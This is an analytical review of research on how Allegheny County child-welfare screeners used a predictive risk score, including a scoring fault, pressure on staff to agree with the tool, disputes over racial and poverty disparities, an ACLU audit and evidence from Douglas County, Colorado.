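Decision records show that screeners investigated many families whose scores were too low, but not why. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed staff at the Allegheny County hotline for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). Staff said they compared the score with a view they had already formed, and often didn't trust the score much. Some followed it anyway because they believed managers were watching how often they disagreed with it.

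The researchers spoke to nine screeners and four supervisors during two visits over two weeks. They used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher sits beside people as they work, asks them to think aloud and follows up with questions. Observation and interviews took about 37.5 hours in all. Four of the screeners had at least five years in the job, and four said they had done the job without the tool.

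The researchers saw few screening decisions in those hours. They watched screeners take 32 calls, only seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half. The rest of the evidence is what people said about their work, and the paper often doesn't give the number who held a particular view. Thirteen people are also a small group compared with the 76 screeners Cheng and Chouldechova counted in the three years to December 2019. And a screener who is explaining each step to a visitor may weigh the evidence more carefully than usual.

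The paper doesn't date the visits, but it says the tool had been in use for about half a decade, which puts them around 2021. The fault had ended in February 2019, but staff remembered the period before that. One supervisor described colleagues puzzling over a score of 19 that nothing in the allegations seemed to justify. From Version 2 onward, the tool should show a 19 as a number only when every child on the referral is 16 or older, so the supervisor may have been remembering Version 1, and possibly a faulty score. Nobody quoted in the paper mentions the fault.

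### Reading the family before the number

Screeners run the tool after they have heard the caller, researched the family and started the report. Some had made a game of betting on the score based on the family's history, and their guesses were often close.

A screener playing this game could have noticed a faulty score. Someone who had just read about two removals and guessed 18 would be surprised to see a 12, and might look again. But scores also surprised staff when nothing was known to be wrong. One supervisor reran a score and saw it change from 14 to 7, with no apparent change to the inputs. Staff who were used to such changes would have had little reason to think another odd score meant the software was broken.

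When the score differed from their own view, staff tried to work out which record had caused the difference and whether it mattered for this child. Kawakami and colleagues saw a screener set aside a parent's criminal record because it showed nothing from the last decade and other details suggested that the parent's life had changed. Staff also discounted scores that they thought came from "retaliation reports," in which separated parents keep reporting each other. In another case, a screener attributed a high score to the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff overrode the score after finding no other immediate danger.

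Staff also corrected for scores they considered too low. In one case, a caller described worrying details about a relative who was visiting a child, and staff investigated despite a low score because the model had no information about the visit. *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), a second paper from the same research visits, reports a similar case. The child had serious behavioral-health diagnoses, but the tool's data lacked the treatment records because the treatment had taken place in another county. Staff eventually screened the referral in.

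De-Arteaga and colleagues had suggested that screeners compensated for wrong scores by checking them against other information. Kawakami and colleagues take their own observations as support, and these do show that staff habitually made such checks. However, the two low-score cases involve facts the model could never have used, whereas the fault kept scores from reflecting facts already in the county's databases. No one in either paper describes finding a record in ClientView that the score should have reflected. The guessing game is weaker evidence, since it shows only that screeners read the files closely enough to find one.

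The official procedure makes one screener and one supervisor responsible for each referral, but staff sat close together, overheard one another and talked through scores that made no sense to them. This may help explain why junior screeners, who could easily ask for help, compensated for low scores about as well as senior ones.

### How much staff thought the score mattered

Most staff told the researchers that the score played a minor part in their decisions. Some screeners said it never changed their recommendation, and one said it should have no role.

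One screener who could not recall the score ever changing a recommendation did change one while a researcher was watching. The screener had planned to screen the referral out but, after seeing a high score, recommended screening it in, explaining, "I have to recommend it," although the score was below the level that would have made screening in mandatory. One case can't show how often this happens, but it was one of only seven recommendations the researchers observed.

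Decision records also suggest that the score influenced decisions more than staff reported. After the tool's launch, the investigation rate rose by 12 percentage points for referrals that merited a flag and fell by 12 points for the rest. If the score caused all of that, it changed roughly one decision in eight. A screener could easily overlook this, because the other seven decisions would have been the same without the score and the cases it changed were probably close calls.

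All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners said the score helped when they were unsure about a referral. One supervisor described an "iffy" referral on which a high score settled the decision. One screener said they followed the score more when in a hurry. Another said they gave it more weight for complaints such as a dirty house, where their own cultural standards might distort their judgment. These accounts fit anchoring better than blind deference, since the screener has already weighed the file and uses the score to resolve remaining doubt.

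Staff found scores from about 10 to 14 the least useful and generally disregarded them because the number came with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among families with shown scores from 11 to 15 during the fault, staff investigated those whose shown score was too low about twice as often as the others. This is consistent with the interviews, since staff would do the same if they were deciding mainly on other evidence. The match is only suggestive because the interviews concern a later version of the tool.

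### What staff believed about the model

In surveys from the tool's first months, most screeners said they felt well prepared to use it. Around 2021, staff remembered brief training from years earlier on how to run the score and read the result. Few recalled being told which facts the model used or how much each counted. The county had limited this information on purpose, fearing that staff who knew the inputs would manipulate them to get the score they wanted.

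Staff therefore worked out their own theories, some of them right:

| What staff believed | What the model did after late 2018 |
|---|---|
| Repeated referrals raise the score | Correct |
| Younger alleged victims get higher scores | Largely correct |
| More people on the report mean a higher score | Correct for parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but the number of children had a negative weight |
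| Any involvement with public services raises the score | Wrong for public benefits, which the model no longer used; behavioral-health records could raise or lower it slightly |
| The allegation has little or no effect (some staff) | Wrong, because the model used broad types of allegation |

The belief that allegations don't affect the score had been correct under Version 1. One screener repeated it to the researchers, then added neglect and caregiver substance abuse to an existing referral, reran the score and saw it rise. The belief that receiving public benefits raises the score had a weaker basis even in the early years, when receiving benefits often lowered it.

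The mistake about the number of children is easy to understand. A negative weight means that an extra child lowers the estimate if everything else stays the same, which it rarely does. Another child may add another father, whose records are then included. One screener described a mother with no child-welfare history whose referral became an automatic screen-in once staff added the father, who had children in other families with long histories. Version 1 also displayed the highest score of any child on the referral. Someone who saw large families getting high scores could wrongly conclude that the model raised the score for each additional child.

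A screener who has a wrong theory about what produced a score can discount it by mistake. Suppose a supervisor sees a 17, assumes it reflects public assistance and dismisses it as unfair to poor families. If the 17 came from earlier removals, the supervisor has disregarded relevant information while trying to correct a bias. Staff knew their theories were unreliable. Several said they would use the score better if they understood it, and one compared using it to religious faith.

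Staff influenced the tool's inputs even though the inputs weren't disclosed to them. One participant, who believed that the type of allegation affected the score, avoided entering too many allegations when they might raise it unfairly. Screeners and supervisors also ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how the score changed.

This makes the decision data from late 2018 onward harder to interpret. If a screener considers a call minor and enters fewer allegations, the score may fall, and the screener then closes the referral. The score and the decision agree, but the screener's opinion influenced both. In Cheng and Chouldechova's data, decisions follow the score much more closely after February 2019. Staff shaping the inputs could be a small part of the reason, though nobody has measured how often they did so.

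### Removal within two years and safety tonight

A screener could understand the model perfectly and still object to what it predicts. The model estimates the chance that a court will remove the child within two years, but staff said their job was to judge whether the child was safe now. Two of them said they looked days to months ahead.

Take the teacher's report about the cold house again, with a score of 19. The screener calls the school back and learns that the landlord repaired the heating that morning and a grandmother now brings dinner every evening. The high score comes from two earlier removals and the mother's jail bookings. Suppose that in 100 families like this one, 45 would have a child enter foster care within two years of an investigation, but only one would have a child come to serious harm in the next month. (Both numbers are invented.)

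The model correctly ranks this family near the top, and the screener is right that the children are probably safe tonight. These judgments support different decisions because the reason to investigate depends on what the visit is for. A visit to look for immediate danger would almost certainly find none. If the county wants to offer help before the family's situation gets worse, a risk of 45 in 100 is a strong reason to go. Neither estimate shows whether a visit would lower that risk.

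The county chose the two-year horizon to make screeners consider more than the present complaint. When screeners resisted, the county tended to attribute it to a lack of trust. Kawakami and colleagues quote a deputy director who said in 2018 that getting screeners to trust the score was "a process." The interviews suggest that trust was only part of the problem. Some staff thought it wrong in principle to base a screening decision on long-term risk. Others were willing to consider long-term risk but did not know how to combine it with an allegation that barely worried them.

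One screener objected that the agency's involvement itself makes removal more likely, since only the agency can remove children. The objection is partly right about the placement model, because its predictions partly reflect how investigators and judges have treated similar families. But it doesn't make the score meaningless, because the county found that children with high placement scores also had more hospital visits for serious injuries, and the agency doesn't decide who goes to the hospital.

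Another screener complained that the model can count help as a sign of danger, when a parent who keeps up with mental-health treatment may be doing exactly what the family needs. The same screener thought older teenagers could be likely to have further contact with the child-welfare system without being in much danger at home. The county gave a similar explanation for many overrides of the flag in 2019.

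### Pressure to agree

Staff had attended or heard about monthly meetings at which the county's analytics team discussed how often staff overrode mandatory screen-ins. They knew of no official limit on overrides, but some felt they had exceeded an unspoken one in certain months. Some said they occasionally went along with the score against their own judgment. A supervisor said screeners would ask whether they really had to send on a high-risk referral with a minor allegation. The supervisor would help them think it through, aware that nobody wants "to be accused of not using the tool."

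These accounts give a motive for deferring to the score, which the studies of the fault could not measure, and they make the signs that screeners deferred to the 41 wrong flags more believable. They don't show that the county penalized anyone for overriding, and the paper reports no such case. But staff had reason for their impression, since the county wrote in 2019 that its default produced too little agreement and that it was considering a stronger approach.

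Having to explain overrides in writing also discouraged staff from disagreeing with the score. The tool's designers required a written reason so that staff would reflect and developers could learn about bad scores. Staff found the writing tedious and usually got no acknowledgment. When replies did come, some staff found them dismissive or even hostile, with explanations of why the score had been right. Several stopped sending comments. The paper doesn't date these exchanges, but if staff received similar replies before February 2019, that could help explain why nobody found the fault during thirty months of wrong scores.

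Staff believed they disagreed with the tool less often than they once had. Decisions did match the scores more closely after the fault ended, but a better model and corrected inputs could explain that equally well, so the records aren't enough to confirm that staff had become resigned to the tool.

Pressure to investigate less came from caseworkers, who carry out the investigations. They complained to supervisors about visits they considered pointless, and supervisors could not easily explain the visits because caseworkers don't see the score. Researchers watched one supervisor close a referral with a score of 13, partly to spare the caseworkers. A screener guessed that the county would need at least 50 percent more caseworkers if staff always followed the tool. The guess shows that screeners thought about the workload they created, so a closed referral need not reflect any opinion of the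 score.

### Trying out other designs

The researchers also developed ten ideas for changing the tool's display, seven of them with sketches, and discussed them with 12 of the 13 participants during the same visits. Some participants could not complete every activity because the interviews took place during their working hours. The table lists the five ideas for which the paper gives response counts.

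| Idea | Staff asked | Thought it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Add or remove people and facts, then see the new score | 8 | 8 |
| List what the model considered and what it could not | 8 | 6 |
| Point out facts the screener may have missed | 7 | 6 |
| Show what happened in similar past cases | 9 | 6 |
| Give staff feedback on their own past decisions | 6 | 4 |

Staff liked the adjustable score because they could exclude a dead relative or an old conviction from the calculation. But two screeners worried at first that they lacked the knowledge to choose what to exclude, or would choose in a biased way. Staff proposed showing the supervisor both the original and the adjusted score, with a written reason for each change. Even with those safeguards, a screener who removes every fact that seems irrelevant may end up with a score that just reflects the screener's own opinion. Kawakami and colleagues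 leave open how much control staff could have before the score stopped adding anything.

De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that a list of the model's inputs might have exposed the fault. Showing only the most influential inputs would have made the fault harder to spot, because the screener would have had to notice that something was missing. Kawakami and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which explanations sometimes led people to follow an algorithm even when it made large errors they might otherwise have caught.

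Staff disagreed most about the similar-cases display. Supporters thought it could make decisions more consistent or help them justify a recommendation. One supervisor rejected the idea, saying of a comparable family, "It's not this case." *Sibyl* (2021), a study by another team whose fieldwork MIT News places in Colorado, reports that screeners there said such comparisons could lead to bias or self-fulfilling prophecies. The objection also applies to the AFST itself, which ranks a family by what happened to earlier families with similar records.

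Staff saw little use for a curve showing the range of scores a family might plausibly have. Some expected to look only at its peak. They were more interested in a warning that a referral was unusual or lacked information, such as the name of a perpetrator. One supervisor thought even this warning was unnecessary, because anyone reading the referral would notice what was missing.

When researchers asked staff to imagine confidential feedback that only they would see, a screener and a supervisor still feared that managers would use it to judge them. Another screener wanted to turn it into a friendly contest. Staff also disagreed with the usual measures of a good decision. One screener noted that a removal can be the harshest outcome or the right one, depending on the danger to the child. A supervisor suggested counting only removals and new reports within 90 days, since a child might enter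 care a year later because their single mother had died.

These responses are all opinions about sketches. The team built no working version and did not test whether any design improved decisions. Testing is especially important here because staff had misjudged how the existing score affected them.

### Practice for new screeners

Several members of the team later tested training in how to use a score. Because nobody can grade a screening decision against a known right answer, *Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) defines good use of a score by how people reason. It uses the term "critical use" for weighing the prediction against information the person has and the model lacks.

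In a randomized online experiment, participants practiced screening child-maltreatment reports with an algorithm's predictions, quickly and with no real family at stake. After practice, novices disagreed with the algorithm much as experienced workers did. Their written explanations showed that they used the report's narrative, which the model did not have, to decide when to rely on the prediction.

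This suggests that novices can acquire some of the habit without years at the hotline, which is encouraging for an agency worried about losing experienced staff. But acting more like experienced workers may not improve their decisions. Cheng and Chouldechova could not tell whether senior or junior screeners in Allegheny County made better decisions, and newcomers trained to match their seniors might copy their mistakes too. The novices in the experiment were also free to disagree with the score. At the hotline, they would have to persuade a supervisor, and closing a flagged referral would add to the override count at the next monthly meeting.

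## Overrides and racial disparities

About 13.5 percent of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but Rittenhouse and colleagues report that roughly half of the referrals to its child-protection system involve a Black child. Screeners also send a larger share of those referrals to investigators than of others. Researchers agree on both facts but disagree about how the AFST affects the gap in investigations. One team found that screeners' decisions produce a smaller gap than following the tool alone would. Another team, which includes two of the tool's developers, found that giving screeners the tool reduced the gap in their decisions. Both teams used the county's records.

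### Screeners with the tool, and the tool alone

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared staff's decisions with simulated decisions based on the score alone. The screen-in rate was 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children in the simulation, and 9 points higher in staff's actual decisions. (Hao-Fei Cheng, the lead author, is not the Cheng who studied screeners' experience.)

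On April 27, 2022, two days before the conference where the team was to present the paper, the county sent them an updated dataset and new steps for preparing it. The team reran all the quantitative analyses and reported the results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The main findings held, but some minor ones changed, including one about the overall screen-in rate.

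Fogliato and colleagues ran a similar simulation for the tool's first seventeen months. They ranked referrals by the score shown to screeners and screened in the highest-scoring ones until they reached the share that staff had investigated. Because the number of investigations stays the same, any change in the racial gap comes from which families are chosen.

| Who decides | Referrals with a Black child | All other referrals | Gap |
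|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

Screeners using the tool produced a smaller gap than the tool alone did in simulation, because they followed the score only loosely and Black families tend to have higher scores. But at the same assessed score, and with the same types of allegation, the odds of an investigation were still about 1.5 times as high if the referral included a Black child. This difference appeared at every level of risk and barely changed when the tool was introduced.

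Partly ignoring such a score shrinks the racial gap in screen-in rates, whatever the reasons for ignoring it. If the county had let the score decide 60 percent of referrals and settled the other 40 percent by lottery, with a 57 percent chance of investigation, it would have screened in 62 percent of referrals with a Black child and 53 percent of the rest. These are the same rates that screeners produced. The smaller gap alone is therefore not evidence that screeners were correcting the tool's treatment of Black families.

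The scoring fault provides better evidence that screeners' overrides were more than noise, because screeners picked out families whose scores were wrongly low, which random overrides would not have done. Whether screeners corrected wrong scores equally well for Black and white families is still unknown. Fogliato and colleagues modeled this but left the estimates out of their paper because the sample was too small for them to be meaningful.

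### Poverty, and what screeners discounted

The poverty figures are harder to explain by loose adherence. Fogliato and colleagues compared children from neighborhoods where at least 20 percent of households were below the poverty line with children from other neighborhoods.

| Who decides | Poorer neighborhoods | Other neighborhoods | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 66% | 61% | 5 points |
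| Screeners with the tool | 58% | 57% | 1 point |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 65% | 54% | 11 points |

The same 60–40 lottery would have left a gap of 6 to 7 points here, but the real gap was 1 point. Screeners may have discounted high scores specifically when the scores seemed to reflect poverty. The regression supports this only weakly, since none of its estimates for neighborhood poverty was statistically significant by the researchers' standard. Those estimates also suggest that, among families with above-average scores, screeners were more likely to investigate those in poorer neighborhoods.

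Cheng's team found the same kind of discounting in interviews. Some screeners set a score aside if they thought it was mainly due to the family's socioeconomic status. The team's GroupLens blog post, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), describes a worker who looked at the parents' criminal and medical records only for evidence of drug abuse. The worker said a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today."

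If Black parents are more likely to have old prison records, a screener who ignores those records will narrow the racial gap without thinking about race. The team accepts that workers may not have intended the effect. This also makes the result fragile, because it depends on which records screeners consider too old to matter. A new manager who told staff to take old convictions more seriously could widen the gap without changing the model.

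### The objection that the tool never decides alone

In April 2022, the Associated Press reported on research that found the tool had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for mandatory investigation in its early years, and that staff had disagreed with its scores about a third of the time. County officials replied that staff could always override the tool, and they called the research "hypothetical."

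Rittenhouse and colleagues make the same objection. They call the comparison with the tool alone purely theoretical, because the county designed the AFST for use under human supervision. If the county had wanted a fully automatic system, it would probably have included the allegation as an input from the start and set a higher cutoff than one that sends more than half of all referrals to investigation.

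The objection is right about the tool's effect on families. Critics who cite the simulated 15-point or 20-point gap as harm the tool has caused are mistaken. But the simulation still shows the direction in which the racial gap in screening decisions would move if staff followed the score more closely.

That was a real possibility because the county had wanted more agreement with the flag and some screeners felt pressure to go along with the score. If supervisors stopped overriding the default for the highest-scoring referrals, the score alone would determine the outcome. The argument that the research is hypothetical because staff can override the tool is reassuring only if they keep overriding it.

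### Before and after the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues asked whether families were better off with the tool than with what came before it. The latest version of their paper, published in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* in July 2026, covers 79,725 General Protective Services referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. The researchers counted a referral as Black if it included at least one Black child, and as white if it included a white child and no Black child.

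Researchers measured the gap between Black and white referrals before and after August 2016. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a staff shortage, would not change this gap. To compare referrals of similar risk across the whole period, they used scores from Version 3 of the model, recalculated back to 2013.

| Outcome | Gap before the tool | Change with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in, all referrals | 10.9 points | −3.3 |
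| Screened in, adjusted for the score and the details of the referral | 6.4 points | −3.1 |
| Screened in, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 points | −6.0 |
| A child removed within three months | 3.5 points | −1.7 |

The tool narrowed the gap most among high-scoring referrals, where about two-thirds of it disappeared. In the unadjusted data for all referrals, the gap narrowed mainly because screeners investigated fewer Black families. The screen-in rate fell by 4.0 percentage points for Black families and 0.7 points for white families.

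For removals, the researchers used Child Protective Services referrals as a comparison group, because the tool could not have affected which of those families received a visit. The racial gap in removals hardly changed in that group, while it fell by 1.8 points among the referrals that screeners could close. The difference between these two changes is the 1.7 points in the table. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from a 3.5-point reduction to a slight increase. The researchers could not use the same comparison for screening decisions, because the screen-in rate for these referrals is always about 100 percent.

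Screeners could have narrowed the gap by leaving more children in danger, so the researchers counted referrals that screeners closed but that ended with a child in foster care within six months. These fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent for white referrals and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent for Black referrals. Investigations that substantiated no allegation also became less common for both groups. Among referrals with the highest scores, however, more investigations than before ended without a foster-care placement. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that these investigations may still have brought families useful services.

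The researchers also estimated how much more often screeners investigated Black families than white families with the same potential for future maltreatment. That gap fell from about 9 or 10 percentage points to 6 or 7. They inferred the potential for maltreatment from foster-care placements, so much of the argument relies on removal as a sign of maltreatment. They acknowledge that removal decisions can be wrong or biased, but they think the tool is unlikely to have changed how often this happens.

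### How far to trust the before-and-after result

Two of the three researchers, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, disclose that the county contracted them to build the AFST, that they still work with the county on other projects, and that they have interests in a data-analytics consulting company. The paper went through peer review, and other researchers can ask the county for the data. Still, a replication by a team with no such ties would be worth more than another analysis by the developers.

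The design may not separate the tool's effect on the racial gap from the effects of other policy changes. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, the county changed nothing else about screening when it introduced the tool. The Stanford evaluators, however, list several policy changes around that time, including compulsory visits to families with repeated, uninvestigated referrals. If callers reported Black and white families at different rates, a rule like that could have changed the gap even without the score.

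The reduction in the screening gap also seems to have faded. In the year-by-year estimates, the gap fell sharply in 2016 and then widened again. However, the reduction lasted among high-scoring referrals.

Grimon and Mills randomly chose which referrals workers would see a score for, which avoided the problem of simultaneous changes. In their trial at another agency, access to the score also reduced the racial gap in investigations. But the reduction was among low-risk children, and Black children made up only about 4 percent of the children involved with that agency. The trial supports the idea that a score can narrow a racial gap, but it doesn't confirm the pattern in Allegheny County.

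### How both findings can be true

Cheng and colleagues compare screeners who have the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compare them with screeners who don't have it. Both results can therefore be right. A tool could have a large racial gap of its own and still reduce the gap among the screeners who use it.

Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of Black families and 40 percent of white families have high scores, and that the county has enough staff to investigate half of all families.

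| | High score: Black / white | Low score: Black / white | All families: Black / white | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 60% / 50% | 50% / 40% | 56% / 44% | 12 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 66% / 64% | 36% / 34% | 54% / 46% | 8 points |
| The tool alone | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 60% / 40% | 20 points |

Before the tool, screeners in this example investigate Black families 10 percentage points more often than white families with the same score. The tool gives screeners a common measure of risk, and that difference shrinks to 2 points. Screeners also pay more attention to the score, which by itself would widen the overall gap because a larger share of Black families have high scores. The first effect is larger, so the overall gap narrows.

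If screeners kept moving toward the score, they would eventually treat families with equal scores almost equally. More equal treatment could then do little more to reduce the racial gap, and following the score more closely would widen it. If the real hotline works this way, some reliance on the score reduces disparity, but heavy reliance increases it. The county wants fewer overrides, which could then undo part of the improvement its tool brought about.

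### The studies that do disagree

The difference in comparisons cannot explain everything, because Fogliato and colleagues also compared screeners before and after the tool's introduction. They found a racial gap of 9 points both times and concluded that the tool neither widened nor narrowed it.

The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because a true reduction of about 2 points would be compatible with both. Fogliato and colleagues had about 23,600 referrals from three years, less than a third as many as Rittenhouse and colleagues. If about half of the 23,600 involved a Black child, chance alone could shift the change Fogliato and colleagues measured by about 2.5 points in either direction, and the rounded percentages add further uncertainty. The 95 percent interval for Rittenhouse and colleagues' unadjusted estimate runs from a reduction of 1.9 points to one of 4.7.

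The two studies' results are even closer for flag-level referrals. Fogliato and colleagues' linear model implies that the gap narrowed by about 7 points for correctly scored referrals with a score of 19 that merited the flag. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that it narrowed by 6.0 points for scores of 18 to 20. The model terms behind the 7-point figure are all too imprecise to be statistically significant, so the agreement may be due to chance. But the lack of a significant effect in the smaller study is weak evidence against the larger study's finding.

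Fogliato and colleagues started their baseline period in January 2015 and put referrals with neither a Black nor a white child in the comparison group, while Rittenhouse and colleagues started theirs in 2010 and left those referrals out.

### Whether the flag narrowed the gap

Rittenhouse and colleagues think the default to investigate high-scoring referrals produced much of the improvement, because it left less room for bias. They warn that a tool without such a default might not have the same effect. The scoring fault makes this explanation doubtful for the early years.

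In a footnote, they write that the fault affected only a small fraction of referrals and that the scores shown were generally close to the true ones. The claim about closeness is fair, but the claim about a small fraction does not match the data that Fogliato and colleagues published, in which most scores were wrong and most of the flags that should have appeared were missing.

Rittenhouse and colleagues used recalculated scores to avoid sorting families by faulty ones, but screeners had seen the original scores. The fault lasted until February 2019, so the flag worked as designed for only about eight of the 38 months they studied after the launch. If the gap among high-scoring referrals narrowed from the beginning, as their yearly estimates suggest, something other than the flag must have contributed.

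The displayed score and closer attention to family history are both plausible explanations. Either would be encouraging for an agency that wants to show a score without a default, but neither study tested them.

### The household maximum and the data behind the score

*The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, examined where the tool's own racial gap comes from. The auditors applied the weights of the model in use in July 2021, a slightly revised form of Version 2, to referrals from 2010 to 2014 and calculated what the tool would have recommended. The results therefore describe the tool and not the decisions of staff.

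They mainly criticize the rule that a household receives the highest score of any child in it. In their example, three children aged 5, 10 and 15 have scores of 5, 10 and 18, and the caller is worried about the youngest. The screener sees only a high-risk label based on the oldest child's score, not the youngest child's low score.

When the auditors scored children individually, Black and non-Black children received most scores at similar rates, with differences mainly at 1 and 20. Under the household rule, scores rose for everyone, but more for Black families. The tool would have labeled 33 percent of Black households high-risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. For referrals that listed five or more people, the figures were 47 and 30 percent.

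Referrals involving Black families tend to include more children, but the auditors found that Black households also scored higher than other households of the same size. Family size therefore does not fully explain their higher scores.

The household rule is defensible because screeners decide whether to send someone to a home, and the visit concerns every child there. The auditors note that the county assessed all the children on a referral long before it had the tool. The chance that at least one child will enter foster care can't be lower than the chance for the child at greatest risk, so using the highest score doesn't exaggerate the danger to the household as a whole. But the rule makes the label harder to interpret, because the score ranks individual children, not households. Showing screeners each child's score would fix that without changing which households receive the label.

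The audit also questions the data used to calculate the score. Some inputs record whether a person has ever been in a particular system, no matter how long ago.

| Someone on the referral has ever been | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| On juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| In the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Eligible for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% |

These inputs added little accuracy. When the auditors retrained the model without any "ever" inputs, its AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing the juvenile probation data had the same small effect on AUC, and would have cut the share of affected families with a high-risk label by more than 10 percent. Dropping the "ever" inputs narrowed the racial gap among referrals with five or more people only from 17.4 to 15.6 points.

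The screener who ignored a ten-year-old prison term was making much the same adjustment in individual cases that the auditors wanted the county to consider for the model. A change to the model would apply to every family, but whether a screener discounts an old record depends on which screener takes the call.

The ACLU asked the county to comment in January and February 2023 and had received no reply when it published the audit. In 2017, responding to an ethical review it had commissioned, the county had defended the tool more broadly, calling it more accurate and "inherently more transparent" than its existing way of making decisions. That claim is hard to reconcile with its own staff's complaint that they did not know how the model produced a score. The county did drop the re-referral model in Version 2, partly on racial grounds.

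### When wrong scores fall unevenly by race

The scoring fault complicates every comparison between Black and white families in the tool's first thirty months. Cheng and Chouldechova found that the mix of errors differed between the two groups, so Black and white families with the same displayed score may have differed in assessed risk.

Take 100 Black and 100 white families who all appear with a score of 12. Suppose the score is too low for 50 of the Black families but only 25 of the white ones. Screeners pay no attention to race. They investigate 40 percent of the families whose 12 is correct and, because the files look worse, 60 percent of those whose score is too low:

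- Black families: 20 + 30 = 50 investigations
- White families: 30 + 15 = 45 investigations

The screeners in the example treated equally risky families identically, but a researcher who compared families with the same displayed score would still find a 5-point racial gap. If the errors had been in the opposite direction, the same comparison could have hidden a real difference in treatment.

Knowing how the fault operated isn't enough to tell whether it lowered Black families' scores more often than other families'. The audit's figures show that Black households had more jail and probation records for it to erase, which could have lowered their scores, but erasing public-benefits records could have raised them.

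Comparing families with equal assessed scores removes this problem but creates another. If the screen showed lower scores for Black families than for equally risky white families, and screeners gave those scores some weight, the fault would have reduced investigations of Black families. The measured racial gap in investigations would then be smaller than it would have been with a working tool.

The scoring error also affects the simulation by Fogliato and colleagues, because they ranked families by the shown score. Their 66 and 51 percent are the rates the faulty tool would have produced alone. With correct scores, the gap might have been larger or smaller than 15 points. Repeating the simulation with assessed scores for the same 10,946 referrals would show how large it would have been.

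These difficulties have less effect on comparisons between senior and junior screeners. Cheng and Chouldechova found that screening decisions varied with the child's race, but they found no evidence that the effect of a screener's experience also varied with race. Uneven errors can distort the gap between Black and white families, but they would distort it in much the same way for senior and junior screeners unless supervisors gave those screeners different kinds of referrals.

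## Evidence from other agencies and other professions

Allegheny County is one of many agencies with a predictive tool, so it matters whether its screeners are typical. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites a 2021 ACLU survey that found 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare and 11 were using it. According to the think tank FREOPP, the federal Administration for Children and Families issued a brief in 2026 on the opportunities such models offer.

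Studies from other child-welfare agencies don't compare wrong scores with right ones, so they can't test whether staff elsewhere would compensate for errors as Allegheny's did. But some include evidence that the Allegheny research lacks, such as recordings of staff reacting to a score and trials that randomly assigned who saw one. The closest evidence on real errors comes from Maryland, where judges received miscalculated sentencing recommendations.

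### What teams in Douglas County did with the score

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers decide whether to investigate a referral. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyzed verbatim transcripts of 41 team meetings covering 207 referrals. The county had introduced its tool in February 2019 as a year-long randomized trial, according to *Douglas County Decision Aid*, a web page by the tool's developers, the Centre for Social Data Analytics. Only some teams could see the score.

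The county's tool resembles the placement model in Version 1 of the AFST. Both use the same scale, and neither uses the current allegation. But no score in Douglas County triggered a default decision, and staff learned in training that the score did not require them to do anything.

A team first looked up the family's earlier child-welfare contacts and the parents' court records, then read the new report and discussed it. The team opened the score only after reaching an initial view. A referral took 12 minutes on average, including about three minutes on the records, four and a half on the report and just under three on the initial discussion.

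This order lets researchers see what a team intended to do before it saw the risk score, whereas Allegheny's data contain only the final decision.

When the score matched the team's view, staff said so and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that matched their own view. That would be a weakness if the county's scores ever had a fault like Allegheny's, because a team that had overlooked an earlier removal and then saw a falsely low score would have no reason to look again.

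Staff ignored scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number," and a score of 8 did not help a team that was already torn over a referral. Allegheny's staff felt much the same about scores from 10 to 14. Staff discussed the scores but never the predicted removal rate that the tool's screen displayed for each one. That rate was under 5 percent for scores below 9 and only 35 percent at 20, so a 12 did not mean that the chance of removal was about even.

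When the score surprised them, staff usually argued that the model was wrong. They said it gave too much weight to old records or to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, and lacked context. One team closed a referral with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the concerns in the family's history. Another thought a score was too high because it reflected allegations against a parent the child did not stay with overnight.

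Some of these explanations rested on mistakes about the model. Staff expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the Douglas County tool did not use them. The transcripts show that staff readily rejected scores, but nobody followed up the families, so it is unknown whether the rejected scores were wrong.

Only two decisions changed after a team saw the score, both toward more intervention. In one, the team had planned to close a physical abuse report involving unexplained cuts but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, the team had planned to close a sexual abuse report because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, they alerted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed combining the two into one investigation.

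Only some of the 207 referrals came with a score. If half did, the score changed about one decision in 50. The comparable estimate for Allegheny was roughly one in eight, but that included the effect of the mandatory flag and perhaps of other policy changes. The gap between the estimates may therefore overstate how much the two counties' staff differed.

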